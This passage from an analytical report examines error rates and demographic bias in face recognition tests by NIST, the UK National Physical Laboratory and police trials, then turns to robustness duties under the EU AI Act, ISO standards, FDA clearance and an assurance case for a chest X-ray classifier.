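| Photographs compared | Best algorithm | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Visa and visa | 0.06% | 0.08% |
| Visa and border | 0.14% | 0.15% |
| Border and border | 0.16% | 0.22% |
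| Mugshot and mugshot | 0.20% | 0.21% |
| Kiosk and border | 0.53% | About 3.7% |

Apart from one outlier, the leading algorithms miss about 60 times as many kiosk pairs as visa pairs. The difference must come mostly from the kiosk, where the camera angle, the light and the traveller's pose all vary. The border photographs can't be the main reason, because algorithms match them well to visa photographs and to each other.

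The article doesn't give the false match rates behind these figures. According to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*, in 2020 NIST allowed one false match in a million for visa photographs and one in 100,000 for mugshots. If NIST still uses those settings, the visa figure comes from the stricter test, and visa photographs have a larger advantage over mugshots than the table shows.

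Many algorithms miss between 3.7% and 4% of the kiosk pairs, which is odd because independent developers would not normally get such similar results on a hard test. One possible explanation is that nearly all of the algorithms fail on the same block of photographs. NIST had such a problem with its database-search test in 2021, and miss rates fell for every algorithm when it removed tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person. The outlier, a first submission from a company called Sparktex, missed only 0.53% of the kiosk pairs. If that result holds up, better software could cut the other algorithms' miss rates by more than 3 percentage points without new kiosks.

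The type of photograph matters much more than the ranking of the leading algorithms. On mugshots, the miss rates of ten of them differ by at most 0.01 percentage points, or one miss in 10,000 pairs.

NIST also measures how evenly an algorithm performs across demographic groups. Biometric Update reports a Gini index at a false match rate of 3 in 10,000, with lower values meaning more even performance. The median was 0.62 and the best algorithm scored 0.25. West Africans were the worst-affected regional group for 97.3% of algorithms, women the worst-affected sex for 98.8%, and people aged 65 to 99 the worst-affected age group for 98.2%. Innovatrics, one of the four joint leaders on mugshots, scored 0.55, while SenseTime, which was third on kiosk pairs, scored 0.73. The index measures only relative inequality, so an agency estimating false matches among elderly women needs the error rate for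 that group.

### The Oxford criticism

In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that accuracy figures as high as 99.95% are weak evidence of how well face recognition works on a street. They object that NIST's photographs are too high in quality, its databases are too small, and the people in test collections don't represent those whom police scan. They acknowledge that 14% of the images in NIST's dataset came from webcams at service desks, but don't think these resemble surveillance footage.

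NIST's tests on border and kiosk photographs address part of the first objection, and they support the critics, because error rates rise sharply in worse conditions. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* found the same pattern in NIST results for 503 algorithms. Of these, 233 were more than 99% accurate when comparing carefully posed photographs with visa photographs, but none was when comparing unposed photographs with kiosk photographs. So the misleading impression comes mostly from which NIST figure people quote. But even a kiosk user usually wants to be recognised and stands still for the camera. None of the five tests in the table includes people walking through a crowd in the rain, so a police force can't use any of them to estimate its own miss rate.

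NIST's search tests use databases of up to about 12 million people, while some commercial tools search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet. False matches usually become more frequent as databases grow, so NIST's results can't be carried over to those tools. This limitation hardly applies to cameras that look for wanted people in a street. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* puts that state's watchlist at around 4,000 people, far fewer than NIST's databases hold. Live operations instead involve a large number of passers-by.

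Canmetin and colleagues point out that a test by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, used to justify live face recognition in London, included few teenagers and no children under 12. The laboratory has since tested three more products with the same volunteers, so these age groups remain underrepresented.

### The Police National Database algorithm

British police use retrospective face recognition to compare a photograph from a crime scene with pictures taken of people in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the national collection at about 19 million images. The photographs that police search with usually come from security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells or social media.

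The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the algorithm that searches this collection. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, with a studio-style set-up, a smartphone and an ordinary camera, and collected their selfies. It then searched for their faces in a database of about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

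With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. That ranking can't protect someone who merely resembles the suspect, because a search without a threshold always returns candidates, even if the suspect isn't in the database. These are the results with a threshold:

| Threshold | Correct person returned | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
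| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The last four columns give false positive identification rates. The Home Office states that at the police's operational setting the algorithm returns the true match in over 99% of searches. In this table, that requires a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The false positive rates are unequal at those same thresholds, so any report of the high hit rate should include them.

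The size of the demographic difference depends on the threshold and on whether it is expressed as a ratio or in percentage points. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people is about 137 times the rate for white people, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. At 0.70, it is 4.4 times the rate for white people, but the gap is 39.4 points. The ratio of 137 is also very sensitive to individual errors. The test included about 1,600 searches for white people, so their rate of 0.04% at 0.80 probably comes from a single false positive, and one more would have halved the ratio. There is no doubt that a large difference exists, since the laboratory found a probability below 0.1% that chance alone would produce one this big.

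Broad groups can hide even larger differences. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false positives but creates a difference in hit rates, with the algorithm finding 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people.

In a retrospective search, a false positive harms the person in the database who becomes a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the crime photograph, so the mix of people searched for also affects who is harmed. The laboratory reweighted its results at 0.70 to match the mix of people police arrest, and concluded that the mix can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. The bias is still clear in the reweighted figures. By the report's arrest numbers, white men make up 69% of the searches but only 29% of the top-ranked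 false candidates. Black women make up 1% of the searches and 9% of those candidates, and Asian men 7% and 27%.

The test is easier than police work in two ways. The laboratory retook smartphone pictures that were out of focus or blurred by movement, and every photograph it used had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police can't retake a picture from a doorbell camera. Cuellar and colleagues' experiment with degraded faces suggests that missed matches would be more common with such pictures.

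The other difference is that the national collection is about 106 times larger than the test database. If a search works like many separate comparisons, the formula for database searches turns a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test into

$$1-(1-0.002)^{106}\approx 19\%$$

and a rate of 2.7% into about 94%. Real rates could differ a lot, because some algorithms don't follow the formula and because the national collection doesn't contain equal numbers from each group. But a police force should not assume that the percentages in the table apply to a search of 19 million images.

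The result also applies only to version 5.5. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec already had a newer version and that its later submissions to NIST made fewer errors for the worst-affected group.

### No false matches in 3,914 searches

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. For *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory repeated the test with the same photographs. Idemia's scores use a different scale. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051, so any threshold between them separates all the correct matches from the wrong ones. The laboratory considers the algorithm equitable at such a threshold because no group has any errors.

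If the 3,914 searches were independent, the rule for runs without failures would put the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate at about 0.08%. They are not, because the laboratory ran about ten for each volunteer. Counting only the 401 volunteers gives a limit of 0.74%, and the limit for the 60 Black women is 4.9%. At the size of the national collection, the formula converts the limits of 0.08% and 0.74% to about 8% and 55%, so the perfect result alone guarantees very little about a real search.

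Even these limits assume that the tester fixed the threshold before the test, but the range from 3,052 to 3,981 comes from the test results. If the laboratory tested another 401 similar people, their highest wrong score would have an even chance of exceeding 3,051. A threshold in the middle of the range, such as 3,500, is much safer than one at the edge.

The results at lower thresholds are more informative than the zero errors in 3,914 searches. The false positive rate fell from 10% at a threshold of 1,860 to 1% at 2,343. If it kept falling at that pace, it would be about 0.004% at 3,500 in the test database, and about 0.4% in a collection of 19 million images. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it gives a reason for optimism.

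Lower thresholds also allow a fair comparison of bias. At a threshold of 2,212, Idemia's algorithm had an overall false positive rate of 2.0%, with rates of 1.5% for white people, 2.4% for Asian people and 2.4% for Black people. At a similar overall rate of 2.7%, Cognitec's algorithm had rates of 0.04%, 4.0% and 5.5% for the same groups. Idemia's algorithm also found every volunteer at 2,212. It is clearly better on these photographs, and this comparison is stronger evidence of that than the absence of errors at 3,500.

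The Home Office's second *Summary* (2025), on Idemia, states only that at some settings the algorithm is accurate without significant demographic variation, and that the Home Office will monitor the service in use.

### A live system tested on recorded video

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers nearby. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory ran the software on recorded video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The 401 volunteers had walked through the crowds about ten times each, with numbered badges that staff scanned to count every pass.

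At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software recognised the volunteers on 89% of passes. The rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on a day at Piccadilly Circus. All five days were bright and sunny, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they walked towards the camera. An operation on a wet November evening would probably miss more people, but the test results can't be used to estimate how many more.

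To measure false alerts, the laboratory removed the volunteers from the watchlist and left 180,000 other faces on it. The volunteers made nearly 4,000 passes and triggered seven false alerts, a rate of 0.17%. Real watchlists are shorter, so the laboratory divided the rate by ten for a watchlist of 18,000 faces (about 1 in 5,700) and by a hundred for one of 1,800 (1 in 57,000).

The risk is spread much less evenly than those averages suggest. Only three people triggered the seven alerts. The group averages imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them and that the software flagged her on half of her passes, presumably because somebody on the watchlist looks like her. A watchlist a tenth as long would probably not include that lookalike, and she would then pass without an alert. If it did include the lookalike, the software would still flag her about half the times she passed a van,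 so the average of 1 in 5,700 does not describe her risk in either case.

The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because differences between groups were not statistically significant. As it notes, a test was unlikely to find a significant difference with only three people affected. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts, and the rate was significantly higher for Black people (1.71%) than for white people (zero). The laboratory judged that setting inequitable for a watchlist of 18,000 because the expected rate for Black women (0.27%) exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 that police guidance suggests for most operations. Raising the threshold from 50 to 55 cut false alerts by two-thirds, to seven, none of which involved a white person. The underlying difference probably persisted, but too few people were affected for the test to detect it.

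The laboratory's earlier test of NEC's NeoFace, which police in London use, showed a similar pattern. ID Tech Wire reports no false positives at a threshold of 0.64 and a significant imbalance against Black people at 0.58 and below.

### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

The police in Western Australia ran a five-month trial of live face recognition in 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final figures as 1,380,882 scanned faces, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts. It reports the errors as 0.00065% and takes this as evidence of high accuracy. Dividing the same nine errors by different totals answers different questions:

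| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a scan produce a wrong alert? | 9 of 1,380,882 | 0.00065%, or 1 in 153,000 |
| How often is an alert wrong? | 9 of 292 | 3.1%, or 1 in 32 |

Someone deciding whether to walk past the van needs the first figure, although a commuter scanned every day faces the risk repeatedly. An officer who has just received an alert needs the second figure, because about one alert in 32 was wrong. If the officer remembered only "0.00065%", they might treat every alert as practically certain.

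The second figure depends on how many wanted people pass the camera. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, a rate about a quarter of that elsewhere. If wrong alerts had been as frequent per scan there as in the whole trial, one or two of the 15, or about 10%, would have been wrong. An alert at the show would then have been more likely to be wrong, even though the software performed no worse.

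Vendors and police forces usually report false alerts as a share of all scans rather than as a share of alerts, which are far fewer. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports an accuracy of 99.9997% in Essex after a single false match. Even a useless camera that never produced an alert would score 100% on this measure. In London, the Metropolitan Police claimed one false alert in almost half a million scans during a pilot in Croydon, but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation. An independent review of the force's earlier trials, cited by Canmetin and colleagues, instead measured correct matches as a share of alerts and could confirm only 8 of 42. Some of the other 34 may also have been correct, so the review can't give an exact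 error rate.

Short trials have the opposite problem of too few scans. An immigration enforcement trial at the port of Holyhead in Wales produced no incorrect alerts among about 7,500 faces, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. If the scans were independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of incorrect alerts is 0.04%, below the trial's target of 0.1%. But that limit is about 60 times the rate in Western Australia, so the trial doesn't show that the Holyhead system was more accurate than the Australian one.

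### Misses in the field

None of these field figures includes wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise. Western Australia's system immediately and automatically deleted the data of everyone who didn't trigger an alert. The British government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes the same practice and adds that police destroy the watchlist after each operation. These are important privacy protections, but they leave auditors no data to search for missed faces.

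The Western Australian trial produced 283 correct alerts, but its published results don't show how many people on the watchlist passed without being recognised. The system would have missed about 35 if it recognised 89% of those who passed, as Corsight's did in the laboratory's test, and 283 if it recognised half.

A police force can add volunteers to the watchlist and count how often the system recognises them, as the laboratory did in 2022. This measures misses without keeping the public's data. The force would have to repeat the test in different weather and at different sites, since the recognition rate varied by nine percentage points between sunny days.

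When a retrospective search returns no match, the operator can't tell whether the suspect has never been in custody or the system missed them because the photograph was too poor. Police sometimes learn of a miss later, when they identify the suspect by other means and find an old custody picture. Those cases are not a random sample, because they include only crimes that police solved anyway.

### From a false match to an arrest

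A false match in a retrospective search should not by itself lead to an arrest. According to the Home Office, a trained operator compares the pictures and passes on a candidate only if the faces appear to match. An investigating officer then checks the match again and looks for other evidence. An innocent person becomes a suspect when the software returns their picture and both the operator and the officer accept the match. A wrongful arrest usually also requires that nobody finds, or looks for, evidence against the match.

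The number of innocent people who come under suspicion depends on both the algorithm's errors and those of the operators who check its results. Suppose, with invented figures, that police make 100,000 searches a year for people who aren't in the database, and that 2.7% of them, or 2,700, return a false candidate. If operators wrongly accept 1% of those candidates, 27 innocent people come under suspicion. If they accept 5%, 135 do. Replacing the algorithm lowers the rate of false candidates, and training operators lowers the rate at which they accept them. The National Physical Laboratory measured only the algorithm's error rate, because it left the operators out of its tests.

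The checks may also be weaker than they sound, because the software selects the people who look most like the suspect. An operator who is usually good at telling strangers apart could still struggle with the top candidates from a search of 19 million pictures.

In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales (HMICFRS) published a review of how forces use retrospective searches. The summary in its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls the technology a valuable tool when officers use it appropriately, but finds that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the report on a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

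A lack of training seems to be part of the problem. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Respondents were only 13% of eligible users, so the shares among all users could differ. But police now make more than 300,000 searches a year, so even a small minority of confused users could do harm.

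The inspectorate also found problems with the images used in searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, mentions users who uploaded blurred photographs or pictures with several faces. The National Physical Laboratory had the second problem in its own test, when a small face in the background caused a false recognition until staff marked the correct pair of eyes by hand. The database also still held some custody pictures that forces should have deleted, so the people in them could become suspects.

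Forces are supposed to catch such mistakes by auditing at least 1% of their searches. According to figures quoted by LBC, two forces had audited the correct number of files and ten had audited more than 1%. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 had sent in incomplete information or none at all. Most forces therefore can't say how often their staff accept a wrong match.

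Documented wrongful arrests are too few and too briefly described to fill that gap. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after software misidentified him, and later blamed a poor surveillance image. The poor image can explain the false match, but not why officers found it convincing enough for an arrest. The British campaign group Big Brother Watch cites the cases of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden in London who ended up in court. It gives no details of the searches, so these cases can't show whether the operator, the officer or both failed to notice a poor match.

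A different kind of failure occurred in London in 2024, when a live system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, who works to prevent knife crime, and officers stopped him in a way he described as aggressive. In live use, officers check an alert partly by talking to the person, so they will stop some innocent people even when they do everything right. How they behave during the stop, and how quickly they accept that the alert was wrong, depends on them and not on the software.

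Nobody knows how many cases are missing from such lists. Big Brother Watch points out that forces don't always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without learning why. Better records would reveal more of these cases, but a force could also test its human checks directly, as the laboratory tests software. It could mix searches for volunteers who aren't in the database into operators' normal work and count how often operators wrongly confirm a match.

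## Standards, approval and the assurance case

A manufacturer usually needs an approval before it can sell a classifier to a hospital or police force. Either can also test one itself, a hospital on its own past images and a police force with volunteers. An approval is a statement that the product meets certain rules for a specific use. How much it shows about robustness depends on what the rules require, who checked the product, and what evidence they saw.

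Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) describes the procedure under the EU's AI Act. The provider of a high-risk system, generally the company that develops it, compiles technical documentation, declares that the system conforms to the Act and attaches the CE marking. The declaration is based on an assessment by either the provider itself or a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Because the CE marking can follow either kind of assessment, a buyer should ask who carried it out.

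### The robustness duty in Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article sets no numerical thresholds, but it directs the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

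The article requires providers to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, but not its robustness. A hospital will therefore find a figure such as sensitivity in the manual, but perhaps not how far it falls when a patient moves during the exposure. The hospital can ask for the size of that drop in the contract.

The article also allows providers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. A system whose network misreads blurred X-rays can comply if a quality check rejects those X-rays and a radiologist reads them instead. This is sensible, because patients depend on the whole process, not just the network. But a system can then be "robust" in the legal sense even if its network is fragile, and the fallback works only if the hospital has enough radiologists to read the rejected images.

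In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those of machine learning research. Researchers treat resistance to accidental noise and resistance to deliberate attacks as two kinds of robustness, while Article 15 deals with attacks under cybersecurity. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, automatically counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but it would still have to meet the robustness requirements separately.

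### Which classifiers the Act covers, and from when

A classifier can be high-risk because of its purpose or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, lists the high-risk purposes. Three are biometric: remote identification, categorising people by sensitive attributes, and emotion recognition. The list excludes one-to-one verification used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database.

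The products route covers medical devices. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, an AI system is high-risk under this route if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and a third party must assess it before sale. EU device law requires such an assessment for most software that helps doctors make a diagnosis, so a chest X-ray classifier will normally be high-risk. Taylor Wessing confirms that AI-enabled medical devices fall under the high-risk rules after the political agreement of May 2026.

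These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for the purposes in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The final text gives these dates:

| Classifier | High-risk? | Article 15 applies from |
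|---|---|---|
| Search for a suspect's face from a security camera | Yes, remote identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Passport gate that compares a traveller with the passport photograph | No, verification | – |
| Face recognition that unlocks a phone | No, verification | – |
| Chest X-ray classifier that needs third-party assessment | Yes, medical device | 2 August 2028 |

The robustness duty does not cover the passport gate, even though its errors can strand travellers or admit impostors. Annex III's separate entry on border control also exempts the verification of travel documents. The classification depends on how the software is used, not on how reliable it is, so the same matching algorithm could be subject to Article 15 in a police search but exempt at an airport.

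In the examples on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, a system that searches stadium camera footage for offenders after an incident is high-risk. A system that checks visitors against a list of banned people at the stadium entrance is not, because visitors actively step in front of it, even though a false match could keep an innocent fan out. The Commission's classification guidelines were a non-binding draft in May 2026, so such borderline cases could change.

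A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy a classifier in 2029 that nobody has assessed under Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption could discourage improvements. A manufacturer that redesigns an old classifier to handle blur better may have to put it through a full assessment, while a competitor that leaves its fragile model unchanged does not. Until 2028, medical classifiers remain subject to device law, which has its own safety and performance requirements.

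### One assessment under two laws

A manufacturer of a medical classifier will have to satisfy both the AI Act and device law. Under the Omnibus, it does so through the assessment that device law prescribes, which will also cover the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15. The assessor also examines the manufacturer's quality management system, its procedures for designing, testing and correcting products.

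Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, points out that this joint procedure was already in the original AI Act, but warns that notified bodies for medical devices may still need a new designation under the Act. The Omnibus lets those with proven competence assess AI systems in the meantime, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. A shortage of qualified assessors could delay approvals, and an assessor new to image classifiers may not notice that a robustness test was too mild.

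MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, objects to applying the AI Act on top of device law. It argues that device law is already rigorous and that the Act's duties add complexity without raising the standard. The association has an interest in fewer duties, and its claim is hard to judge for robustness without knowing which blur, noise and scanner tests notified bodies already demand. The European Parliament and Council answer in the Omnibus that the Act addresses risks specific to AI, including poor robustness, and complements product law without duplicating it.

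Lawmakers may move closer to the industry's position. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law and other product laws already give equal or better protection. It can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including the robustness duty in Article 15, as long as overall protection does not fall. That duty could therefore become narrower for X-ray classifiers a year before it applies. Mondaq describes a separate December 2025 proposal to make device law the main regime for AI-enabled devices.

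### What the ISO standards require

Because the Act sets no numerical thresholds, much depends on technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). According to Data Protection Report, three of the standards for the AI Act were available as drafts for public comment in May 2026, covering risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. Most of the standards were still in preparation.

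The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report, which can inform readers but can't impose requirements. It surveys assessment methods and lists possible measures, such as accuracy, specificity and AUC. Part 2, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods, the family of proofs described in the section on verification. Part 3 was still in development in November 2025, when Tamponi and colleagues wrote that they expected it to add tests and metrics. Neither published part sets a pass mark, so a manufacturer can apply Part 2 correctly and still prove that only 20% of its test images keep their label.

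ISO/IEC 19795 sets rules for measuring the performance of biometric systems. Testers must describe the people, equipment and conditions, count failures to capture an image, and report false match and false non-match rates as the standard specifies. The standard distinguishes tests on stored data, tests with volunteers in a simulated setting, and tests of a working system with its real users. A newer part covers differences in performance between demographic groups.

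ISO/IEC 19795 has no pass mark either. If a product is labelled "Tested to ISO/IEC 19795", a border agency can expect that a laboratory measured the error rates properly, but not that they are low. The agency has to set its own limits or use a scheme that sets them, such as FIDO's. Standards of this kind are still useful because they set common definitions. Without these, one vendor could leave refused photographs out of its error rate while another counted them, and nobody could compare the two products.

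### Who chooses the perturbations?

Tamponi and colleagues accept the need for shared definitions, but object that general standards leave the most important choices to the provider: which changes to apply to the images, how strong to make them, which measure to protect and how much loss to accept. The provider has a commercial reason to choose tests that its product will pass. The mild tests of the coronary classifier show how easily this can happen.

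They argue that the right choices depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A classifier for CT scans may have to handle differences in scanner model, patient size and radiation dose, which don't apply to a system that reads text. The right measure varies too. In one of their examples, a filter that selects safe videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. False alerts may be acceptable in a shoplifting detector if it catches most thieves.

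Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of standards. General standards would define principles and terms, and standards for particular fields would identify the relevant risks. A shared collection of methods and benchmarks would accompany these standards, and providers could add new tests to it. They note that the Commission, in its request for standards, asks for sector-specific specifications where appropriate.

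The case for general standards is stronger than this criticism suggests. Committees take years to agree on a standard, so a list of perturbations for today's scanners could be out of date by the time it is published. Developers could also train on the perturbations in a fixed public list, and Di Salvo and colleagues showed how much that can inflate a score. A single pass mark may suit nobody, since a clinic where a radiologist reads every image can tolerate more errors than one without a radiologist.

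These are good reasons not to fix every number in a standard, but weaker reasons to let the manufacturer alone choose the tests. A standard for chest X-rays could require results for blur, exposure and at least one unfamiliar type of detector, each at increasing severity until performance collapses. Buyers could apply their own limits to the published results, and an assessor could keep some test conditions secret to make it harder to train a classifier for the test.

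Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, show how one might choose the conditions. They looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) and found no robustness assessment for 31.4%. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets. They consider this weak because the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. Only 9.8% had results from external sites.

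They recommend writing a robustness specification for each task before testing, which lists the situations in which performance matters most. A conventional robustness test of a model for brain scans might allow any change within a certain mathematical distance of the original. Theirs would use common scanner artefacts and distortions of the organ. For a model that drafts reports on magnetic resonance images, their specification includes:

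- scanners from the four largest manufacturers
- differences in scanning mode, contrast, cropping and resolution
- common imaging artefacts, with permission to refuse very poor images
- the order in which signs of a disease appear over time
- irrelevant requests and images from other types of scanner

Each item on the list can become a few measurable tests. The list is much closer to what a hospital encounters than a pixelwise perturbation ball is, and a radiologist could read it and notice what is missing.

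However, the example specification does not state how severe the artefacts must be, how much performance may drop or how many scans the classifier may refuse. A manufacturer could meet it by testing only mild artefacts or by having the classifier refuse every difficult scan. The method also does not determine who writes the list. If the manufacturer does, Tamponi and colleagues' objection applies again, so radiologists and hospitals should at least help to draft it. Even they can list only the problems they have thought of, and few people would have listed the left-right markers on X-rays before researchers discovered that networks relied on them. A specification should therefore supplement tests at new hospitals rather than replace them.

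### FDA clearance, planned changes and recalls

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises most AI-enabled medical devices through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. This comparison often doesn't require a clinical trial.

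In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers test on data independent of the training data, report results for relevant groups of patients, and give the uncertainty of each figure. It also encourages plans for monitoring performance after sale. These recommendations are not binding, and the draft sets no general limit on how much accuracy a device may lose on blurred or unfamiliar images.

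The FDA handles retraining and other updates through predetermined change control plans. It published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

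Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retrain its classifier for a new X-ray detector and release the new version if it finds at least 86% of cases in a test on 500 X-rays with disease. This is better than having no agreed test, but repeated attempts weaken it. A version that truly finds only 84% of cases has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer trains ten such versions and submits the best one, it is much more likely to pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new images for each.

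Recalls are one sign of how often problems appear after authorisation. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) were recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. They link the recalls to a lack of clinical validation.

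Problems that surface soon after authorisation probably existed beforehand, and more thorough testing might have found some of them. But newer devices may also attract more attention, and devices with and without clinical studies differ in other ways, so the link between missing studies and recalls doesn't prove that one caused the other. A recall doesn't always remove a product from the market, since the term also covers corrections such as software updates.

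*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviews the public summaries of 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24%). Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised, and 145 gave separate results for men and women. Manufacturers may have done more testing than the summaries show, but a hospital can use only the results available to it.

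A low rate of product recalls is weak evidence that classifiers are robust, because a loss of accuracy is harder to notice than a crash. A classifier that finds 75% of tumours at one hospital instead of 85% may never lead to a complaint. Detecting the loss requires comparing the classifier's output with later diagnoses, which the hospital has but the manufacturer usually doesn't.

The AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt their plans to their products. That flexibility is useful, but if providers' plans measure different things, it will be harder to notice when several hospitals have the same problem.

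### An assurance case for a chest X-ray classifier

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that conclusion into smaller claims, each with its evidence and assumptions. It can cover a particular hospital's radiographers, patients and staffing, which neither a CE marking nor an FDA clearance does. Engineers have long written such cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft.

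Suppose a hospital takes 2,000 adult chest X-rays a month, 100 of which show pneumonia. It wants a classifier to decide the order in which radiologists read them. The radiologists would read flagged X-rays within an hour and all others within a day, so a miss would delay a diagnosis but shouldn't prevent one. The assurance case's overall claim is that this use is acceptably safe at this hospital. All the numbers are invented.

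| Claim | Evidence | Untested assumption | Safeguard in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The classifier flags at least 85% of pneumonias | It flagged 276 of 300 past cases from this hospital | Future patients resemble past ones | A radiologist reads every unflagged X-ray within a day |
| 2. Ordinary blur rarely hides a pneumonia | With blur as strong as the worst in a typical month, it still flagged 273 of those 276 | Software blur has the same effect as a moving patient, and no other defect occurs with it | A quality check refuses blurrier images, and a radiologist reads them first |
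| 3. The classifier works for ward patients and outpatients | It flagged 186 of 200 ward cases and 90 of 100 outpatient cases | It doesn't rely on some other clue that happens to accompany pneumonia | Any doctor can request an urgent reading, whatever the software shows |
| 4. Unflagged X-rays don't wait too long | In a four-week trial, radiologists read 98% within a day | They keep this up when staff are ill | The system alerts the duty radiologist after 20 hours |
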